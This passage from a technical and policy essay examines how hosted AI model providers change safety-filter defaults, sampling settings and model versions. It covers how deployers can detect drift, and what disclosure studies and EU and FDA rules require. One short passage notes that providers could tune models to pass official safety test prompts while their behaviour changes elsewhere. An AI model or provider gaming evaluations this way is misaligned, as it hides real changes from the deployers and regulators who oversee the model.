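    system_instruction="You answer questions about our bicycles.",
    safety_settings={
        "HARASSMENT": "BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE",
        "HATE_SPEECH": "BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE",
        "SEXUALLY_EXPLICIT": "BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE",
        "DANGEROUS_CONTENT": "BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE",
    },
    generation_config={"temperature": 0.2, "top_p": 0.95, "top_k": 40},
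)
```

The name ending in `-001` is a snapshot, so the program kept its model when Google moved the aliases to `-002`. The four thresholds would have kept the filters on even if the shop had later chosen `-002`, where the filters were off by default. The shop needed to pin both the model and the thresholds, because setting thresholds doesn't prevent a model change, and a snapshot eventually has to be replaced.

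Even this call doesn't cover everything. On the day Google introduced the new filter default, it also released a fifth adjustable filter, for election-related content. Programs written earlier couldn't have set a threshold for that filter, so they inherited whatever default Google gave it. The call also has no parameter for how readily the model itself refuses.

Using a fixed model snapshot doesn't prevent changes to the servers that run it, either. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic report on three bugs that made Claude Sonnet 4's answers worse while the interface stayed the same. One was a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests.

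### When the threshold stays and the scores move

An explicitly set threshold can still give different results if the scores it applies to change. The user who reported shifted ratings on Google Cloud's community forum had explicitly set Gemini to block only text with a high probability of being unsafe. The test message contained two strong swear words and a threat to kill. With the 001 snapshot, the filter rated the message high for harassment and dangerous content and blocked it. With 002 and the same code, the filter rated it low or negligible in every category and let it through.

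Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a filter gives each text a score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything that scores 0.7 or more. The provider then recalibrates the filter:

| | Old score | New score | Result at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.75 | 0.55 | Blocked before, allowed now |
| Message B | 0.65 | 0.60 | Allowed both times |

The deployer's explicit setting is still 0.7, but the function f in the formula from the first section has changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would block message A again, but it would also block message B, which the old filter allowed. Once a recalibration changes how texts rank relative to each other, no single threshold can reproduce all the old decisions.

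Someone who replied in the thread thought an updated filter was the likely cause, because Google doesn't version the adjustable filters separately from the model.

The user next chose the strictest threshold in all four categories, and still saw comments pass that seemed unsafe. The ratings also varied. Perspective, a separate classifier that the product already used, always rated one toxic phrase 98.8% likely to be toxic, but on one run Gemini's filter rated it negligible in every category. A milder comment, rated 50.2% by Perspective, once got a high harassment rating from Gemini and was blocked. Testing with a single message may therefore mislead a deployer, though a handful of messages isn't enough to conclude that the new filter was worse overall.

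The user decided to keep Perspective even though this adds a request per message. A second filter makes a product less dependent on the model provider's defaults, although a hosted filter can change too. An open-weight classifier that the deployer runs on its own machines changes only when the deployer replaces it.

### Values that the provider caps or ignores

Setting a value explicitly helps only if the provider uses it. When Google moved `gemini-1.5-flash` to the 002 snapshot in November 2024, a top-k of 64 became 40 without an error, because the new model accepted nothing higher. *Inconsistant Top K limit in Gemini API and Vertex AI* describes a project that used 64 in the Gemini API and then moved to Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for AI models, where the same value produced an error that stated the permitted range. The cap itself probably matters little, since a model's forty-first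 choice of token is rarely likely.

According to Google's migration guide, the Gemini API ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both released on 21 July 2026. The model reference page *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the values that apply instead, which are a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. A deployer who sets the temperature to 0, hoping for more consistent refusals, gets 1.0 and no error. Custom values do cause an error for two other settings, which penalize repetition, according to the same page.

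| Setting in the program | Service and model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k of 64 | Gemini API, `gemini-1.5-flash-002` | The API uses 40, without an error |
| Top-k of 64 | Vertex AI, in the forum report | Error |
| Temperature of 0 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | The API uses 1.0, without an error |
| Custom repetition penalty | Google Cloud, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Error |
| Temperature of 0 | Future generations of Gemini | Error |

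Google did phase the change in. For the previous model, Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* described the three settings as "no longer recommended". A user in the forum thread *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* reported that they still worked through the API. In scikit-learn's deprecation cycle, the old behaviour continues while users see the warning, whereas Google's settings stopped working before the introduction of an error, which will come with a later generation of models.

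On 8 October, Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`. If the forum user was right, a program that requested the older model with a temperature of 0 ran at 0 through 7 October and at 1.0, the provider's default, from the next day. The switch would have overridden a value the developer had set explicitly, as the advice on pinning recommends.

How much this affects safety is uncertain. Larsen found that decisions on harmful requests were less consistent at higher temperatures, but only in small open-weight models. Google recommends writing explicit rules in the system prompt to make answers more predictable. These rules can narrow what the model does, but they don't remove the randomness in how it picks tokens.

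### When the pinned model is withdrawn

Providers eventually retire old models. According to Google's *model versions*, a request on Google Cloud that names a retired model typically gets a 404 ("not found") error. A product that relies on that model stops working, and its owner has to choose a replacement.

The Gemini API used to work in a similar way. A December 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown as the point at which a model is "completely turned off". But Google now forwards many requests for withdrawn models to other models. On 18 September 2026, it limited Gemini 2.5 to existing users and assured them that these models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". Google deprecated `gemini-2.5-pro` and `gemini-2.5-flash` 45 days later, on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's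 announcements. Since 1 December, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have gone to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and requests for `gemini-2.5-flash` have gone to `gemini-3.5-flash-lite`.

A program that pinned `gemini-2.5-flash` therefore got a different model after 29 days' notice. Some developers write the first words of the model's answer themselves to control its format. The new model doesn't accept this, so their requests now fail and they know something is wrong. Programs that set a temperature still run, but the API ignores the value.

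Pins can be short-lived even on the newest models. On 13 October 2026, Google released `gemini-4-argon`, which it described as its most capable model. From 15 December, nine weeks later, Google will send requests for Argon to `gemini-4-carbon` instead. A deployer who spent the first month testing Argon before launching a product would have about one more month before needing to test again. Google notes that Carbon can use more tokens for reasoning, and advises developers to check their time limits and maximum answer lengths.

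Forwarding keeps products running when their owners miss the announcement, as Kim's data on late migrations suggest many would. But the new model then reaches users before the deployer has tested it. The only way to avoid this is to track withdrawal dates, test the successor before the old model is withdrawn, and change the model name in the program.

### The default effort level in Claude Code

Users of a finished product inherit more default values than deployers who call a model directly. Claude Code users, for example, inherit a default effort level. Higher effort means more reasoning, which generally gives better results but takes longer and uses up a customer's allowance faster.

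Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes what happened after the company changed Claude Code's default effort level. The default was high when Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code in February. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. On 4 March the company made medium the default and explained the decision in a dialog inside the program.

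Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and made the effort selector more visible, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic restored the high default.

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users complained the company hadn't highlighted the change. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a pop-up had told them. Most library users never get a notice that prominent. Both accounts may be accurate, since people often close a dialog without reading it. Some users who stayed on medium may have preferred the faster answers, while others may not have connected the worse results with a setting.

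Two other faults overlapped with this one or followed it:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Default value |
| Claude's earlier reasoning deleted on every turn, in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Bug |
| Instruction to write shorter messages added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Inherited instruction |

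Users could undo only the first change, the one to default effort, by choosing a setting. In mid-April, Pro subscribers who used Claude's desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, couldn't do even that. Nolan quotes a Microsoft research manager who had set effort to its maximum and still found the tool "extremely sloppy" over the previous two weeks. The deletion bug might explain that, although nobody has confirmed it.

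The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first its staff did not reproduce the problems in their own use of the product or in evaluations. The instruction about shorter messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the system prompt to measure their effects.

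These faults concerned the quality of Claude's coding, not its safety, and they did not affect deployers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API. But the case suggests how hard detection can be. Anthropic needed weeks to separate the causes even though it had the old and new code, the prompts and the usage data, while an outside deployer usually has only the model's answers.

The company has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually roll out any change that might lower the model's intelligence.

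### Testing for a change

A deployer can run similar tests from the outside by regularly sending the model a fixed set of prompts and comparing the results with earlier ones. Chishti and colleagues propose a version with three parts. A "production contract" lists what the model must do in a particular product, with a measurable limit for each requirement. The test prompts are grouped by type of risk. A "compatibility gate" then compares each group's results with the contract and holds back an update for review if any group misses its limit.

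Their example is an assistant that writes code for servers. The contract might require over 95% of its database functions to pass their tests, 100% of its structured data to have the right format, and no security violations. A mental-health service could write a similar contract requiring, for instance, that the model give a crisis number in at least 99% of conversations that mention suicide.

The grouping matters because an average can hide a serious decline. Suppose a deployer has 450 ordinary test prompts and 50 about self-harm:

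| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts handled correctly | 402 of 450 (89%) | 425 of 450 (94%) |
| Self-harm prompts handled correctly | 48 of 50 (96%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| All prompts | 450 of 500 (90%) | 460 of 500 (92%) |

The overall score improves, while the share of self-harm prompts that the model gets wrong rises from 4% to 30%.

A deployer can use tests to block an update only if it also controls when the update takes effect. With a snapshot, the deployer can test the new version while customers still use the old one. If the deployer uses an alias, the provider switches versions first, so the same tests can only detect a change after the switch. The deployer can then rewrite the prompt, add a filter or move to another model, but some customers will already have used the new version.

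Chishti and colleagues tested their method on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 programming prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each one three to five times by hand in Claude's web interface. Login and database functions remained stable across the models, while structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 answered one request in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested data. Either change could break a program that expects one exact format.

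They also report that one database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change to Anthropic's servers. Chance explains this at least as well, since they note that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. A model that fails a test 20% of the time will still pass it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

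The trial shows that a small team can carry out the procedure, but it shows little else. The web interface doesn't let users choose a snapshot or fix the sampling parameters. The researchers set their limits by intuition, and none of their prompts tested whether the model refuses harmful requests.

A deployer who cares about refusals could count changed decisions directly. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a theoretical paper on running AI systems safely, suggest this measure of drift between version t and the next:

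D = Pr[g<sub>t</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>t+1</sub>(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a transfer to a human. D is the share of requests whose outcome type changes. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts move from refusal to answer and another 10 move the other way. The refusal rate stays the same, but D is 20%, and the deployer has 20 conversations to read. Abbas and colleagues point out that such changes may be improvements, and that D doesn't count answers that get worse without changing type. They recommend keeping one permanent set of test prompts and adding a fresh set at each update to cover new kinds of requests.

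The drift measure D needs a baseline, because a model that chooses its words at random can respond differently to the same request. If a model refuses a request half the time, two runs of the same version will give different outcomes half the time. The deployer can measure this baseline by running the old version twice. Only drift above the baseline is evidence of an update.

Stored results should include more than the final decision. The user who tested the 002 snapshot noticed the change because the API returned a rating as well as a decision. In the invented example above, message A's score fell from 0.75 to 0.55. A deployer who logs scores could see that drop even if the threshold were above both scores and the decision stayed the same.

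### How many test prompts are enough?

Whether a deployer can detect an inherited change depends almost entirely on the size of the change. Suppose a deployer has ten prompts, and the provider's filter blocks each with a probability of 90% before a change to the default and 10% after it. The deployer investigates whenever the filter blocks fewer than five. If nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 6,800 rounds. After the change, it misses the problem about once in 600 rounds. Ten suitable prompts a day would have been enough for a deployer to notice the new Gemini default.

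Ordinary traffic can reveal a change that large without any test prompts. If a product's filter normally blocks 50 messages a day, spread evenly, the chance of no blocks in a given two-hour period is only about 1.5%. Half a day without a block would be almost conclusive evidence of a change.

Small changes in refusals are far harder to detect. Suppose an update raises a model's rate of complying with harmful requests from 2% to 4%. A product with many users would then give twice as many harmful answers. In a test of 100 harmful prompts, the deployer would expect two harmful answers before the update and four after it. But even if the true rate stayed at 2%, the test would produce four or more harmful answers about 14% of the time.

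A standard formula gives the number of prompts needed on each side of the comparison:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The rates before and after are p₁ and p₂. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed. The number 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test detects a real change of this size 80% of the time. For a rise from 2% to 4%:

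n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

| Change in the rate | Prompts needed per side |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |
| 70% to 67% | About 3,760 |
| 2% to 3% | About 3,820 |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | About 11,700 |

The third row is similar in size to the 3% drop that Anthropic eventually found in Claude Code, though the company didn't publish the rates. A test set of a few hundred tasks would usually miss a change like that.

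The 1,140 prompts should all be different. Sending 114 prompts ten times each also produces 1,140 answers, but a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again. If it made the same decision every time a prompt was repeated, the deployer would have only 114 independent results.

Testing the same prompts before and after the update can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose the new version complies with 2% of the prompts that the old version refused, and no prompt changes in the other direction. Among 390 prompts, about eight will change. If changes in both directions were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time, so six are enough to conclude that the model's behavior has shifted. A test of 390 prompts will show at least six changes about 80% of the time. This is the best case, because random variation adds changes in both directions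 and raises the number of prompts needed.

Labelling errors also increase the number of prompts needed. Most deployers would have another model judge whether each answer complies. If the judge correctly labels every harmful answer but also labels 5% of the refusals as compliance, the measured rates become 6.9% and 8.8%, and the deployer needs about 3,140 prompts per side instead of 1,140.

Testing by risk category also takes many prompts, since each category needs its own large set. More categories also produce more false alarms. With ten categories and a 5% significance level, at least one will give a false alarm in about 40% of test rounds (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Before blocking an update, a deployer can check the alarm with little effort by repeating that category's test with new prompts. Chishti and colleagues list the choice of limits as an open problem because strict limits cause false alarms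 and lenient ones miss real declines.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

A deployer whose tests can't detect a small decline might still try to catch the individual answers that an update has made wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs of such errors. They compared old and new versions of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. A newer model usually scores higher overall but gets some questions wrong that its predecessor got right. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

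One possible sign is the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. Another is the difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to the same text. Confidence was the better guide on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, but comparing versions helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. Combining several comparisons rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

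The confidence signal also works better when researchers already know which questions the old model got right, which a deployer can't know in advance. Sheng and Lu first considered only those questions on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The signal ranked an answer that had become wrong as riskier than one that was still right 82% to 85% of the time. Without knowing which of the old model's answers were correct, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

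Sheng and Lu then tested a simple safeguard that sends the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This fixes some new mistakes but loses some improvements. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems. They also picked the signal used to rank requests by risk after seeing the results, so a deployer who had to choose beforehand might do worse.

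None of the tests covered refusals or harmful requests. The signals also require access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models don't expose. And the safeguard works only while the old version is running. Deployers who used `gemini-2.5-flash` through the Gemini API have been unable to send those requests to the old version since 1 December 2026.

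## What do AI providers disclose about such changes, and what does the law require?

A deployer whose tests reveal a change in refusals may still not know what caused it. The provider knows what it changed and could tell its customers in a dated note. Abraham and Bucknall examined how much of this information providers publish.

The study scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It used only evidence that any outsider could obtain, such as documentation, release notes, terms of service and the API's responses. Across 29 questions, the companies averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The study assessed seven hosting services, including Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, on only four questions.

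Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if the provider has not publicly linked it to a named version and a date, which is a narrower meaning than programmers give the word. Google's new filter default for Gemini would not count as silent, because Google announced it and named the versions affected.

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
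| Public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety figures, such as refusal rates | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that deployers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that the evaluated system is the one in service | 0 of 9 |

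Release notes matter most for changed defaults. Nearly every provider keeps them, but mainly to record new models and prices. Google's changelog, for example, left out the new filter default.

Even with a well-documented model, an outsider may be unable to tell which version the published safety scores describe. OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but doesn't link them to any of the dated snapshots offered in the API, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Anthropic comes closest to providing this link. According to its report on Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers still have to trust that the name in the API's response refers to the same model, system prompt and filters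 that Anthropic tested.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a single usage policy for their whole service. The rules on what a model snapshot may be used for can therefore change even if a deployer has pinned that snapshot.

Two hosting services already keep better records, so such records are technically possible. Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents, and keeps old versions available. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model, since precision can affect the answers. Groq runs one of the same open-weight models but does not disclose the precision it uses.

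The scores measure public disclosure, so a provider that privately warns its customers about a changed filter gets no credit unless there is public evidence of the warning. One person scored the companies, and the co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore them. Parts of Meta's API were open only to a waiting list during the study, which may have lowered its total. The totals also combine very different things. For example, Cohere earned 22 of the 35 points that applied to it, a slightly higher share than OpenAI, although its terms of service forbid benchmarking.

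Five other providers have broader clauses against building competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. Providers are unlikely to enforce such a clause against a shop that tests its own chatbot. A research group that wanted to publish a monthly record of each model's refusals would have more reason to worry. That record would most help small deployers who can't afford to run thousands of test prompts. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for public-interest testing.

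### Notice for retired models and for changed settings

The study's six questions about deprecation all concern retiring models. They cover, for example, how many days' notice a provider promises before withdrawing a model, and whether the old and new versions overlap. The questions about changes in behaviour cover whether the provider describes the change and notifies developers, but not how far in advance.

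Providers usually give weeks or months of notice before withdrawing a model, but they don't always give notice before changing a default. Google's new filter default and Claude Code's lower effort level both reached some users on the day they were announced.

Providers have a reason to announce a withdrawal, because customers will complain if their programs stop working. A changed default rarely prompts such complaints, so providers have less reason to announce it.

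A notice period for retired models still gives some protection against changed defaults, because a deployer who has pinned a snapshot has time to choose a successor and read about its filters. A deployer who uses an alias may get no such notice.

Retirement dates also depend on which company hosts the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A deployer therefore has to follow the announcements of the company that hosts the model, which may not be the company that made it.

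### Three proposed triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would oblige providers to act after certain changes:

- **Capability:** The provider must repeat its full safety evaluation if a model's benchmark results shift by more than a set amount, if its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or if it gains a dangerous capability it lacked before.
- **Drift:** The provider must update its documentation if the model's answers to a large set of prompts move further than a set limit from its earlier answers.
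- **Component:** The provider must log any change to the parts around the model, such as system prompts, classifiers, routing, tools or the computing budget for each answer, and disclose it within a fixed period.

The component rule would do the most for deployers who inherit defaults, because it doesn't depend on anyone measuring a difference in behaviour. Several of the changes from 2024 to 2026 would probably have fallen under at least one of these rules:

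| Change | Likely trigger |
|---|---|
| Gemini's filters off by default | Component, and capability if harmful answers rose enough |
| `deepseek-chat` pointed to a new model | Capability or drift, depending on the test results |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | Component |
| Temperature ignored from Gemini 3.6 Flash | Perhaps drift, since the list of components omits sampling parameters |
| vLLM's new sampling defaults | None, because the proposal is for hosted services |

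Unlike a deprecation cycle, the component rule may not give deployers advance notice. The provider would have to disclose a change within a reporting window, which could begin when the change takes effect. A deployer would then learn why the answers had changed, but too late to set a threshold before the change.

Abraham and Bucknall do not settle how large a shift should count, and they warn that providers could game any threshold. A provider could tune its model to behave consistently on the official test prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, would make this harder but not impossible.

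A provider could also stay under a threshold without trying to. Suppose the rules require action when the refusal rate changes by two percentage points or more from one version to the next. Five updates that each lower the rate by 1.5 points would lower it by 7.5 points in total without requiring action. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation would catch the drop at the second update, when it reaches three points.

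### What EU law requires of model providers

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though many of its rules start later. The Act calls a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model a "downstream provider". It calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer", whoever built the system.

Since 2 August 2025, companies that newly offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to give downstream providers documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and information about its training data. The FAQ doesn't mention default thresholds, sampling parameters or system prompts, although a provider could reasonably include them in the instructions. Free and open-source models are exempt under certain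 conditions, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

The provider must offer this documentation without being asked and keep it up to date, which is a weaker duty than giving notice. A provider can update a web page without telling anyone, and a deployer who read the page a month earlier won't know that it now gives a different default. Still, a page that contradicts itself about the default, as Google's safety page did, could hardly be called up to date.

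Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, or by other adequate means. The code contains measures on documenting models and reporting updates. But Abraham and Bucknall criticise current frameworks, including the Act and the code, for relying on words such as "material" and "substantial" without clearly defining when a provider must disclose a change.

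These duties also concern the model more than the system around it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that a company never creates a new model by training its own model further. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Changing a filter setting takes no training, so even a drastic change would fall below this threshold.

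The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the businesses that build on the models.

Under the Act, the European Commission can check more than a customer can. It may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may request access through an API or to the source code. With this access, it could compare the system in service with the one in the provider's safety report. The detailed procedure took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027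 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

### When a changed filter counts as a substantial modification

Stricter rules will apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

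Suppose a company sells a hiring tool built on a hosted model, and the model's provider turns off a hate-speech filter by default. If the tool's summaries of applicants begin to include slurs or biased remarks, and the company hadn't planned for such a change, the change could well be a substantial modification. It probably isn't one if the summaries stay the same because the model never wrote such remarks. The question doesn't arise for a chatbot that answers questions about bicycles, because it isn't high-risk.

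Schnurr lists changes that official guidance should cover because they could alter a system's risks, including reconfigured filters, changed safety thresholds, and new system prompts that unlock capabilities. In one of his examples, a personnel department uses a vendor-provided control to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. This may shift the risks even though nobody has changed the code or retrained the model. Schnurr treats this case as unresolved, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

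None of these rules on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, left in place everything already in force.

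Even after the rules take effect, the maker of the hiring tool may not hear about the filter. Schnurr finds the Act "largely silent" on how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. The closest thing to a notice duty is a requirement that the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. The amendment extended this requirement to the supply of AI models. In *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in March that negotiators for the European Parliament wanted to extend such duties to providers of general-purpose models.

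The maker of a hiring tool could use this rule to ask for 60 days' warning before any filter default changes. But the regulation sets no such period, and a small company may have little bargaining power with a large provider.

When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has a separate duty to share technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not make such a change. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether a provider that has made this statement could still owe its customers a written agreement as a supplier.

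The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't intended for this but can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to do it, its provider must have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's introductory text mentions refusal training, safe prompt design and content filters as examples. A company that switched off such a filter by default in an image generator could therefore break the law if the remaining safeguards were inadequate, even if it announced the change.

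### Changes that a regulator has approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical AI set out future changes in advance in a "predetermined change control plan". *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the plan's two parts: the kinds of change the manufacturer expects to make, and how it will make them while keeping the device safe and effective. The manufacturer also monitors how the device performs in use.

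To take an invented example, such a plan for an alarm that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse might let the manufacturer set the threshold anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80, as long as the alarm still catches 95% of emergencies in a fixed set of past cases. The plan would allow a change to 0.75 if it passed this test, but not a change to 0.90. Library maintainers usually announce a single new value, whereas a change plan defines a range of values and the test that each must pass. The manufacturer can therefore act quickly within limits that somebody else has reviewed.

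The AI Act has a similar exception. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write that assessment, since a broad one leaves more room for later changes.

Approving changes to one system in advance doesn't protect the systems that depend on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's AI to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another vendor's AI to raise the alarm on the ward afterwards. The alarm uses a stricter threshold for patients the first system rates as high-risk. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on newer data, as its change plan allows, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings no longer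 mean what they did when the second vendor tested its alarm, so the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

A medical product built on a hosted general-purpose model has the same weakness. The manufacturer can promise a regulator to keep its own changes within a plan, but it can't promise the same for a model provider that hasn't agreed to the plan. Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a provider's update can alter a regulated product without visibly changing the product's code, and that a large enough shift may require a new assessment or a report to the regulator. Such manufacturers have a strong reason to pin a model snapshot and to ask how long it will remain available.

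### The case against telling deployers more

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that disclosing every update would make AI systems harder to use. A doctor treating an emergency has no time to read release notes, and people who receive many trivial notices may overlook an important one. A provider that announced 20 changes a month to its prompts, filters and routing would send each customer 240 notices a year. If one in 20 mattered to a customer, they would have to read all 240 to find the 12 relevant ones.

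They propose telling people only about changes large enough to affect how they should use the system, with different thresholds for different roles. An engineer might see every change to a hospital's alarm, while a nurse would hear only that it will now go off more often. This works well if whoever sets the thresholds knows what the users do. A hospital knows what its nurses do, but the provider of a general-purpose model knows little about its customers' products. Stripe had the same difficulty when it considered automatic upgrades.

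A public, machine-readable log would avoid some of this. The provider would record every change, and each deployer could use a program to pick out the entries that concern its model and the settings it leaves unset. Two of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study already publish their release notes in a machine-readable format. Such a log would spare people most of the reading, but only if the provider labels its changes consistently.

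The burden on providers is a stronger objection to some duties than to others. Someone who already knows about a changed threshold can log it in a few lines. Repeating a full safety evaluation or conformity assessment is far more work, and Schnurr fears that too broad a definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. He would exclude routine updates and perhaps add a periodic check on whether many small updates had added up to a large one. The think tank that published his paper received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. It states that these members are not responsible for the content. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist their proposal because it would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and leave them less flexibility.

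Disclosure might also help attackers. People who want dangerous content could learn from a notice that a provider has loosened its filter for it, and a detailed description of a new filter could help them get around it. Abraham and Bucknall don't discuss this risk. It is probably small for a default that customers can set themselves, since attackers can read the same documentation as everyone else and could detect a change as large as Gemini's with a few test prompts. The risk is more serious for safeguards that customers can't see or adjust. For those, a provider could disclose the date of a change, the models it affects and whether it allows more or less, while keeping the filter's rules and any known weaknesses secret.

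## When should a safety default change at once instead of after a warning period?

A deprecation cycle gives users time to prepare, but if the old default is dangerous, everyone who relies on it stays exposed until the cycle ends. Two Python libraries had defaults that posed the same danger. NumPy's developers changed theirs in a bug-fix release, without a warning period. The developers of PyTorch, a library for building and running AI models, warned users for six months before changing theirs.

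Both defaults concerned pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects. These instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer, so loading a stranger's pickle file may run the stranger's code.

### NumPy's change in a bug-fix release

NumPy's `load` function reads saved arrays, and needs pickle only for arrays of Python objects other than plain numbers. In *numpy pickling problem* (2015), Berg considered refusing pickle by default but was "not sure that is not going too far". From version 1.10.0, callers could pass `allow_pickle=False` to refuse pickle, but the default was True. The documentation already warned that loading pickled data can run arbitrary code, as a commenter noted in Red Hat's *CVE-2019-6446 numpy* (2019).

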